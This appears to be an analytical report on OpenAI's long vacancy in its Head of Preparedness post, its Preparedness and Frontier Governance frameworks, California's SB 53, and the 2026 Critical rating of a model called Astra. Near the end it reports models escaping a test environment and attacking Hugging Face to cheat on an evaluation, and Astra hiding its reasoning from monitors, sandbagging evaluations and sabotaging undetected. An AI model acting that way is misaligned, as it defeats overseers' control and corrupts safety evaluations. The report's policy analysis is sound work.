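GPT-4.1 was unlikely to have a hidden catastrophic capability, and SplxAI's finding does not show otherwise. Two days after GPT-4.1's release, the SAG found o3, a stronger reasoning model, below High in every category. OpenAI's decision did more harm to outside scrutiny. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models.

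Under the 2025 framework, the SAG decides whether an ambiguous model is covered, but GPT-4.1 came out a day before that framework did. A head of Preparedness might have argued for a system card, since producing the cards had been part of Quiñonero Candela's job. But even while he held that job, OpenAI released its deep research tool in February, weeks before publishing the tool's system card.

### What could a head have changed?

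A head would have had the best chance of improving the tests of ChatGPT agent. During SecureBio's testing, the agent's behavior apparently changed, and it began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. Its scores on two sets of biology questions fell below o3's. OpenAI disclosed the problem but published no repeat of those tests. A head could have asked for another run, or for a novice trial longer than an hour. A more accurate result might have made little difference in July, because OpenAI had already chosen the more cautious classification, but it would have mattered more for a model that OpenAI was inclined to rate below High.

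Work outside the three Tracked Categories was more vulnerable to the lack of a head. The 2025 framework lists five Research Categories, including a model's ability to copy itself, to work for long periods without direction, and to underperform on purpose in safety tests. OpenAI promised to develop better ways of measuring them and to share summaries where feasible. Its April system card for o3 included outside tests of autonomy and deception. Its July system card for ChatGPT agent, a product designed to act on its own, gave no results for any of the five.

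OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them, or may have thought the o3 results were recent enough. But it could launch models without this research, just as it could without forecasting, so the team needed a head who would insist on it.

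## Why did the post stand open, and why was it advertised in December 2025?

OpenAI does not seem to have explained publicly why it waited about nine months to look for a new Head of Preparedness. Judging from dates and published documents, the most likely reason is that it divided the job among several teams in April 2025, and that this worked well enough until its models came close to the High threshold in cybersecurity.

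### The advertisement

OpenAI published the listing on about 18 December 2025. The job board MisuJob gives that date, and Teal, another job site, showed the listing as five days old on 23 December. The news coverage came after Altman promoted the job on X on 27 December, and it continued into January. On 6 January, Garner (2026), in *Why Chat GPT Now Needs a Head of Preparedness*, called the post a new role, though Mądry had used the title two years earlier.

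OpenAI offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity for a full-time job in its Safety Systems department in San Francisco. It wanted someone with deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field who could produce rigorous work "on tight timelines". The head would lead a "small, high-impact team" and be the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations.

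That last phrase shows that OpenAI now wanted one person to be responsible for all of its preparedness work. This reversed much of what the company had said in April, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the work, including evaluations and mitigations.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) kept its role in governance, so the other half of the April reorganization stayed in place. The new head would help people interpret test results and make sure they informed launch decisions. SiliconANGLE reported that the head would also set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. The listing doesn't give the head that authority, and under the 2025 framework those decisions go through the SAG and OpenAI's leadership.

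The head would also be responsible for more work than a small team could do. The safeguards for ChatGPT agent had included training, monitoring, account bans and protection against theft, which are jobs for different groups. OpenAI expected the head to coordinate this work by "partnering broadly" across the company, so the head would probably have to persuade people who reported to other managers.

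OpenAI left forecasting out of the listed duties, although it had been one of the Preparedness team's main jobs in 2023. A head might have made forecasts anyway, because building threat models and keeping the framework up to date would require some view of what future models could do.

### Altman's post and the framework

Altman called the job "a critical role at an important time". He wrote that OpenAI had a strong foundation for measuring what its models could do, but needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse those abilities and how to limit the harm. He added that these questions were hard and had little precedent, and that many ideas that sounded good had "edge cases". He also warned applicants that the job would be stressful and would involve difficult problems almost immediately.

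He named four subjects, three of which were already Tracked Categories in the 2025 framework.

| Subject | What Altman wrote about it | Place in the 2025 framework | Place in the job listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | OpenAI saw "a preview" of models' possible impact in 2025 | None | None among the duties |
| Computer security | Models were beginning to find critical vulnerabilities | Tracked Category | Named as a major risk area |
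| Biology | OpenAI had to work out how to release biological capabilities | Tracked Category | Named as a major risk area |
| Self-improving systems | OpenAI had to gain confidence that running them was safe | Tracked Category | Not named, but part of the framework the head would run |

Altman put mental health first, but it appears in the job listing only among the employee benefits. Mental health also doesn't fit easily into the framework, because OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

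The known cases fell far below that bar. Seven complaints filed in California in November 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged four people to kill themselves and had drawn three others into delusions (Athrappully, 2025, *OpenAI Looking to Hire ‘Head of Preparedness’ to Tackle AI Dangers*). The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). OpenAI wrote in the framework that its wider safety work dealt with many harms too small to count as severe.

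The true number could be much higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in September, so even a rare effect could harm thousands of people. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI disclosed in October that more than a million people a week discussed severe mental distress with ChatGPT, though the data did not show that the chatbot had caused the distress.

Mental health would have to meet several criteria besides scale to become a Tracked Category. OpenAI would need tests that closely tracked the danger and a plausible path from the model's abilities to the harm. The harm would have to be something that people could not have caused at that scale with the tools of 2021, and it would have to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI could argue either way on the last criterion, because a death is impossible to remedy but the company can change a chatbot when it notices that long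 conversations are making some users worse.

Altman was therefore describing a wider job than the framework did. He may have wanted the new head to expand the framework, since the listing includes revising it as new risks or "external expectations" emerge. He may also have been using "preparedness" loosely, to cover the public's concerns about AI at the time.

OpenAI already had other people working on mental health. Andrea Vallone, who led its model policy safety team, reportedly played a key role in shaping how ChatGPT responded to distressed users. She announced in November, a month before Altman's post, that she was leaving, according to Tech Digest. Her exit left OpenAI short of a leader in this area, but nothing in the listing suggests that the Head of Preparedness would take over her work.

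### Could one person do the job?

Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, called the post "close to an impossible job" in Business Insider's *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill*. She said OpenAI released products very quickly, and the head would sometimes have to tell Altman to slow down or give up a goal.

The head could tell Altman to slow down but could not make him, which strengthens her objection. To persuade him, the head would need good evidence and his trust, and would have to keep that trust after bringing him unwelcome results.

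Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, expected OpenAI to look for an experienced technology executive instead of another academic like Mądry. He said academics tend to be more cautious, and OpenAI would want someone who could protect its public image on safety while letting it keep growing. He thought the company would choose someone "on brand", though not quite a yes-person. But OpenAI asked for technical judgment and testing experience, and did not mention public relations. It eventually hired a safety specialist from Anthropic.

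Gizmodo's *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’* discussed the post in light of OpenAI's commercial plans. Altman had strongly implied that he would raise annual revenue from about $13 billion to $100 billion in less than two years, partly through new consumer devices and AI that automates science. Gizmodo imagined the head of Preparedness designing safeguards for all of these products while Altman pressed for revenue.

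Gizmodo also listed invented citations in legal filings, fake bikini pictures and abusive videos of historical figures among the problems a head might face. Most of these fall outside the framework, which covers a few ways a model could cause mass harm. The commercial pressure was real, however, and would affect decisions about biology and cybersecurity as much as any others.

### Why did OpenAI leave the post open?

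Neither Altman's post nor the listing gives a reason for the gap. OpenAI wrote in the listing that it had "invested deeply" in preparedness and that the work "remains a major priority", and asked the new head to "expand, strengthen, and guide" the program. It did not mention that nobody had publicly held the job since March. The articles about the search described the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership but did not include the company's reason for waiting.

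Four explanations are plausible, and each would have left different records inside OpenAI.

| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had removed the post on purpose | A staff chart or internal announcement from spring 2025 without the post |
| Safety had lost priority | Cuts in the team's staff, budget or computing power |
| OpenAI could not find anyone suitable | Interviews or rejected offers between April and December |
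| Someone was leading the work informally | Test plans and reports that the same person regularly approved |

No such records are public, so the case for each explanation rests on what OpenAI did and when.

The best evidence suggests that OpenAI left the post open deliberately. In April, the spokesperson described the spread of the work as part of a reorganization, and Obsolete reported no plan to find a successor. The framework OpenAI published the same day assigned no duties to the Preparedness team by name. Quiñonero Candela's exit also did not seem to surprise the company.

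OpenAI also returned to a similar arrangement later. In August 2026, a spokesperson told TNW that separate research leaders covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. This is not direct evidence of what OpenAI was thinking in April 2025, but it makes it more plausible that the company considered a team without a single head reasonable.

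One passage in the 2025 framework counts against this explanation. OpenAI wrote that its next models would need reliable safeguards, which required "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". Deliberately removing the main coordinator at that moment would be odd, though OpenAI may have expected the SAG to coordinate instead, since the group had just taken over all governance.

OpenAI may have been able to leave the post open because someone was leading the team informally. Johannes Heidecke ran Safety Systems, including the preparedness evaluations, and the department finished the safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July without a named head of Preparedness. OpenAI may have seen little reason to hire one while launches were going ahead. This would also explain why most of the neglected work, such as research on models that copy themselves, was not needed for a launch. But it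 is not known whether Heidecke or someone below him made the daily decisions.

There is much less evidence for the idea that OpenAI searched for nine months and found nobody. There is no known advertisement for the post before December, and OpenAI announced a hire less than seven weeks after advertising, even with the holidays. Quiñonero Candela, who knew the job better than almost anyone, had been head of recruiting since late June. OpenAI could also have named one of its own staff as acting head, as it had effectively done in July 2024.

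OpenAI may still have searched privately, because companies often approach senior candidates without advertising. The Decoder reported that in February Altman called the successful applicant "by far the best candidate", which implies that he had compared several people. He did not say when he began looking.

It is harder to judge whether safety had lost priority. Jan Leike's complaint that safety had come second to products dates from May 2024, and the reports of rushed testing mostly concern work done before the vacancy. During the vacancy, OpenAI put considerable effort into its biological safeguards and released ChatGPT agent under the stricter rules for models rated High, though the evidence did not clearly require them. A company that had lost interest in catastrophic risk could easily have justified a lower rating.

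OpenAI may nonetheless have cared about these safeguards and given little thought to the post. It could easily have afforded the salary, which was a tiny fraction of its revenue, and if Altman had badly wanted a head in April, he could have appointed one. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI deliberately reorganized the job or made it a lower priority, because a company might spread a job over several teams either to get it done better or because it no longer thought the job needed a senior person.

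### Why December?

The most useful missing fact is when OpenAI decided to hire. Listings for senior jobs usually take some time to approve, so OpenAI could have made the decision in November or earlier. If it decided in the summer, the events of that autumn could not have caused the decision.

California's new law on frontier AI is a poor explanation for the timing of the listing, which appeared two weeks before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had signed the law in September, and a company that needed a new executive to comply would have started looking then. OpenAI could not expect to fill the post in two weeks over the holidays, and it did not. The "external expectations" in the listing might include new laws, but the phrase could equally refer to customers or the public. OpenAI also later addressed some legal duties, including those under a European Union code of practice,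 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

The lawsuits over mental health influenced Altman's post more clearly than they influenced the decision to hire. Engadget connected the search with a year of accusations about ChatGPT's effects on users, and Altman's post supports that connection because it began with the subject. But he wrote it nine days after the listing appeared, and the listing is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted the new head to do.

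OpenAI was also responding to the accusations in ways that did not require a Head of Preparedness. Rogelberg reported that it had set up an eight-person council on users' wellbeing, changed how ChatGPT handled sensitive conversations and made crisis hotlines easier to reach. In early December it announced grants for research on AI and mental health.

The explanation that OpenAI was hiring for the sake of its reputation has the same weakness. Quartz described the hire as, at minimum, an attempt to look like a company that could release frontier models responsibly. It suggested that OpenAI was making one person responsible in response to critics who thought it treated danger as a matter of opinion. Newswav's *ChatGPT maker hiring ‘head of preparedness’ to deal with dangerous AI* recalled accusations that OpenAI exaggerated the danger of its technology to promote its tools and attract investors.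 Advertising a well-paid job to guard against that danger could serve the same purpose.

However, OpenAI did not act as though publicity was its main aim. The listing was on job boards for nine days before Altman mentioned it. His post then drew attention to the vacancy and led reporters to recount how many safety leaders the company had lost. Rogelberg cited an analysis that found 418 large companies had warned investors that AI could damage their reputations, but that figure is about business in general and doesn't explain why OpenAI acted in December.

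Cybersecurity is the explanation that best fits the timing of the listing. On 10 December, eight days before the listing appeared, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity capability. In the listing, OpenAI said it wanted a head because it expected models to keep improving and its safeguards were becoming more complex, and both reasons applied to cybersecurity that month.

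Biology had reached High in July, five months before OpenAI advertised the post, so the explanation also has to account for that gap. Part of the reason may be that misuse is harder to prevent in cybersecurity. OpenAI could train ChatGPT agent to refuse detailed help with dangerous biology and accept some loss to legitimate researchers. Similar refusals on cybersecurity would harm legitimate users much more, because a company looking for flaws in its own software asks a model many of the same questions as a criminal looking for a way in.

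OpenAI therefore planned to give some customers working on cyberdefense greater access than the public, but had not decided which abilities to restrict. It was also setting up a Frontier Risk Council of outside security experts to advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse. Altman described the same problem in his post, asking for someone to help give defenders the best tools while keeping attackers from using them for harm.

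The framework also requires more safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity than for one rated High in biology. Both need protection against theft and against misuse by customers. Before using a High cybersecurity model widely inside the company, OpenAI must also protect itself in case the model acts against its developers' intentions, because a skilled hacking model could attack the systems meant to contain and monitor it. This extra protection involves OpenAI's engineers and researchers as well as the staff who protect its products, which makes a single coordinator more useful.

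OpenAI's announcement of 10 December did not mention the vacant post, and neither Altman nor the listing gave the cybersecurity forecast as the reason for the search, so the connection remains an inference. But the warning was timely, because OpenAI disclosed a High cybersecurity rating for a coding model in early February, within days of announcing its new head.

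## What did the vacancy suggest about the framework's standing, and did 2026 bear it out?

OpenAI went about ten months without a Head of Preparedness and broke no rule by doing so. That raised doubts about whether anyone inside the company could insist on following the Preparedness Framework, whether anyone outside could enforce it, and whether OpenAI would follow it once that required sacrifices. The company filled the post in February 2026, let it fall vacant again around the end of July, and soon afterwards declared a model Critical for the first time. It delayed some of its most important training to build safeguards, which is good evidence that it took the framework seriously. But it had said it expected to update the framework beforehand and apparently did not, and it read the rule on halting development narrowly.

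### Could anyone inside OpenAI insist on it?

The vacancy looked worst because, from late March 2025, nobody below the CEO had the job of pressing for the framework's work as a whole. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) relied on tests that other people ran, and Heidecke had all of Safety Systems to manage. Few companies would leave the finance chief's post open for ten months without saying who was responsible for the accounts. OpenAI could leave the Preparedness post open in this way because neither version of the framework requires a head of Preparedness.

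The vacancy weakened the framework, even though it removed no formal check. The head had never had the power to insist, and the board and the SAG kept their roles. But everyone below the CEO had to rely on persuasion, and OpenAI had lost the person best placed to persuade him.

Dylan Scandinaro announced on X on 3 February 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic to take the post, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*. He wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Altman expected OpenAI to be working with "extremely powerful models" soon and wrote that Scandinaro "has his work cut out for him", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Altman's public backing would have helped Scandinaro persuade colleagues, but there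 is no sign that OpenAI gave him more authority than earlier heads had.

In July OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. The Next Web reported that Heidecke was leaving and that Saachi Jain had become interim head of Safety Systems. Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios, so OpenAI lost the two people who had done most to keep the framework going during the vacancy in the same month. It still had a Head of Preparedness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

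Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics said a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Both effects are plausible. Safety staff who work alongside researchers can ask for monitoring before a training run begins, when it is easiest to add. But they also report to Glaese, who is responsible for research progress, and may find it harder to tell her that a model is not ready. The SAG's recommendations still go to OpenAI's leadership, though much of the evidence behind them would come from people who work under Glaese.

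The same month, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Scandinaro was still head of Preparedness, so filling the post had not been enough to make OpenAI's testing safe.

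### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

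OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that the leaders for its three areas of risk all reported to Jain. Engadget, which had repeated the original report, apologized for the error. Its understanding, given in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), was that Scandinaro no longer led the team and that nothing else about the team had changed. TNW added the denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

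The two accounts agree that senior staff run separate areas of risk and that there is no Head of Preparedness. They differ on whether those staff still belong to one team. That depends on details OpenAI has not given, such as whether they share a budget and plan their work together.

Scandinaro moved to working on the safety implications of self-improving AI, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Self-improvement is one of the framework's Tracked Categories, so the framework still covered the subject of his work. It is unclear whether he is one of the leaders who report to Jain.

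OpenAI had returned to roughly the arrangement of April 2025, although this time it named the person all the leaders reported to. Jain's job has the same drawback as Heidecke's, because Preparedness is only part of it. The pessimistic reading of the vacancy therefore holds up on this point. OpenAI treated the post as optional in 2025 and again in 2026, about two months after its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it.

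However, OpenAI gave other staff a new way to stop dangerous work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on 18 August 2026, describes a system that monitors models during training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

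The Preparedness Framework gives no one below OpenAI's leadership an instruction to stop as clear as this one. This instruction also requires staff to have a reason to continue, whereas they would usually need a reason to halt. But it applies only to a model that is misbehaving at that moment, so it would not help someone who thought a launch was premature or a test was too weak.

### Could anyone outside enforce it?

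OpenAI promised a dedicated team in 2023, but in 2025 it left the team without a head and removed the team's name from the framework. For most of the vacancy, outsiders could criticize these decisions but had no obvious way to prevent them. A defender of the framework could reply that the law was about to change. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, a month before the vacancy ended.

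SB 53 requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks carried out by AI, and models that evade human control. They must also describe how they protect their models from theft or tampering.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm.

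Companies must follow the frameworks they publish and may not make misleading statements about whether they have. A company generally has 15 days to tell the state if someone gains unauthorized access to its model, or it loses control of the model, and injury or damage results. It has 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Penalties depend on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts, and they could reach millions of dollars, which is little money for OpenAI. CTech put the company's annualized revenue in August 2026 at about $40 billion, or $5 million in a little over an hour. An official finding that OpenAI had broken its safety promises would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially while it was preparing to go public.

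SB 53 does not appear to require a named officer. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI has declared to be its framework under the law, makes a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance and names no individual. Its brief account of internal governance says that the company maintains suitable structures and conducts legal and compliance reviews, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. If this satisfies SB 53, OpenAI could have left the head's post empty throughout 2026 without breaking the law.

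#### The Midas Project's complaint

In the first week of February, as Scandinaro was announcing his new job, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

The 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High in cybersecurity. In its complaint, The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, which means working toward a goal for a long time without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

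OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment, including the SAG's, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

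The critics' reading fits the text better. The 2025 framework contains the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but OpenAI used it to describe one of the dangers of a High model. The list of required safeguards next to that description has no such condition.

OpenAI has a better defense elsewhere in the same document. One way to satisfy the misalignment requirement is to show that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, so evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy would have mattered on either reading. But critics read the document as requiring OpenAI to make a full case that the model was safe and have the SAG judge whether that case was sufficient, while OpenAI read it as requiring no further proof unless its tests suggested autonomy. OpenAI did not fully trust those tests.

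The requirement is also hard for outsiders to check. It applies to large-scale use of a model inside OpenAI, which the public cannot see.

California's attorney general has not publicly resolved the complaint. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty seems to have followed. The Midas Project got OpenAI to explain publicly how it read its own rule, but has not been able to make the company change course. In 2025, no outsider could have expected to get such an explanation under threat of a fine.

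In July, other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, the kind of danger the rule was meant to address. OpenAI later evaluated the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them to the models it was testing internally. Whether the framework required those safeguards is arguable, because an internal test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment".

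#### A second framework for the law

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. OpenAI used that freedom on 28 May, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and made it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, its official plan under the law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

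The two documents define dangerous cyber capabilities in nearly the same words. The new one calls the top two levels Tier 2 and Tier 3 instead of High and Critical. But it leaves out both the misalignment requirement that the Midas Project had cited and the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It lets OpenAI continue developing a model if the remaining risk is acceptable.

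OpenAI could therefore probably break either of these promises in the Preparedness Framework without breaking its official plan. A regulator might disagree, since OpenAI also wrote that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and a misleading statement about its compliance could still be illegal. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the second framework to escape the complaint, and it also needed a document for the European Union's code of practice. But the separation makes the Preparedness Framework harder to enforce in court.

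The law did push OpenAI to cover more in other respects. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "harmful manipulation", a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped in 2025, though the company calls its approach exploratory and does not yet test for this risk before launch. OpenAI must also assess the framework every 12 months, publish important changes within 30 days, and consider every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. These deadlines require some of the reviews and disclosures that a persistent head of Preparedness might have pushed for.

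Outsiders also had powers that did not depend on OpenAI's promises. After the attack on Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general told the company that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cited press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with data from simultaneous evaluations.

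Later in August, OpenAI asked for a stronger law, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It wanted California to require monitoring and better security while companies are still training and evaluating models. OpenAI's own safeguards had just failed at that stage, where SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot easily afford them, but that they might also be necessary.

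### Did OpenAI follow the framework when a model became Critical?

A skeptic could accept that OpenAI followed the framework in 2025 and still doubt its commitment, because the High rating for ChatGPT agent did not force OpenAI to stop anything. A defender could reply that OpenAI chose that rating when it could have justified a lower one. Neither side could settle the argument until the framework required a major sacrifice from OpenAI, which happened in August 2026 with a model called Astra.

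| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet its new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework |
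| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the rating was much more direct than it had been for ChatGPT agent. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

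Experts then gave Astra harder targets. It combined previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser so that opening a single file let Astra run commands on the computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system. The framework's Critical threshold describes a model that can do this kind of work across many such systems without human help.

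#### The promised update

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It apparently did not do so. On 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was still saying that it would update the framework. When it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it used the 2025 threshold almost word for word and did not mention a new version.

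OpenAI could have published an update in the last two weeks of August, but that would probably have been too late. It had based its warning of 7 August on tests of Astra, so the model may well have had Critical abilities by then.

"Expect" is a weaker word than "will", and OpenAI was open about the need to change its approach. But the 2025 framework contains several pages on safeguards for High models and no equivalent for Critical ones. Because of the delay, OpenAI had to work out the stricter requirements in a hurry, after it already had a model that needed them.

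The lack of a head does not fully explain the missing update. The December 2025 job listing included keeping the framework up to date among the duties, but no new version appeared while Scandinaro held the post from February to July. He may have been working on one, which the SAG and OpenAI's leadership would have had to approve.

#### The promised halt

The 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Its 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), limited the pause to activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number of other jobs remained on hold.

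This can reasonably be defended on two grounds. First, the rule requires OpenAI to specify its safeguards but does not forbid work that already meets them. OpenAI described stricter controls on the day it gave its warning, then stopped whatever fell short. Second, the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not formally make that finding until September.

The second defense is weak, because a company could avoid a halt by delaying the finding. The framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards even when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical. The first defense is better, but it depends on whether OpenAI had finished specifying the controls. OpenAI was still setting higher standards for its largest training runs in the second half of August, and it does not seem to have published a Critical standard comparable to the one for High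 models.

OpenAI followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording. It held back the training it considered most dangerous until it had stronger protections, and let smaller work continue under tighter control. A reader of the 2025 framework would have expected a complete stop, and then an explanation of the standard that allowed work to resume.

OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pauses, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It accepted the pauses and the monitoring while competing with Anthropic and preparing for a stock market listing. The framework was only part of the reason, because the attack on Hugging Face had already led to the first two-week pause and to pressure from state officials. But the framework gave OpenAI a published threshold against which to judge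 Astra, and a reason to tell the public before it was certain of the result.

It is less clear who made these decisions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it reported what the SAG had recommended, but in its August and September announcements about Astra, it wrote only that "we" had reached each conclusion. Scandinaro, Heidecke and Agarwal had all left their posts, so an outsider could not tell who had vouched for the most dangerous model OpenAI had released.

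#### The release

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face attack, giving models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

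OpenAI's monitors, however, rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules of its own accord, and argued that the model's better behavior was the main protection.

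That argument may be right, but it makes the second layer of protection less useful against a model that has learned to hide what it is doing, the case where that layer would matter most. OpenAI alone decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The framework does not say how much evidence such a decision needs, a weakness critics had already pointed out in 2025.

A month later, OpenAI shelved the launch of a later version of Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). This is stronger evidence of commitment than the September release, because the company gave up a product. It is not known whether the failed tests were part of the Preparedness Framework or separate checks on the model's behavior.

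The same week, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. He called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, but thought the company was moving too quickly from one launch to the next to take the necessary care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.
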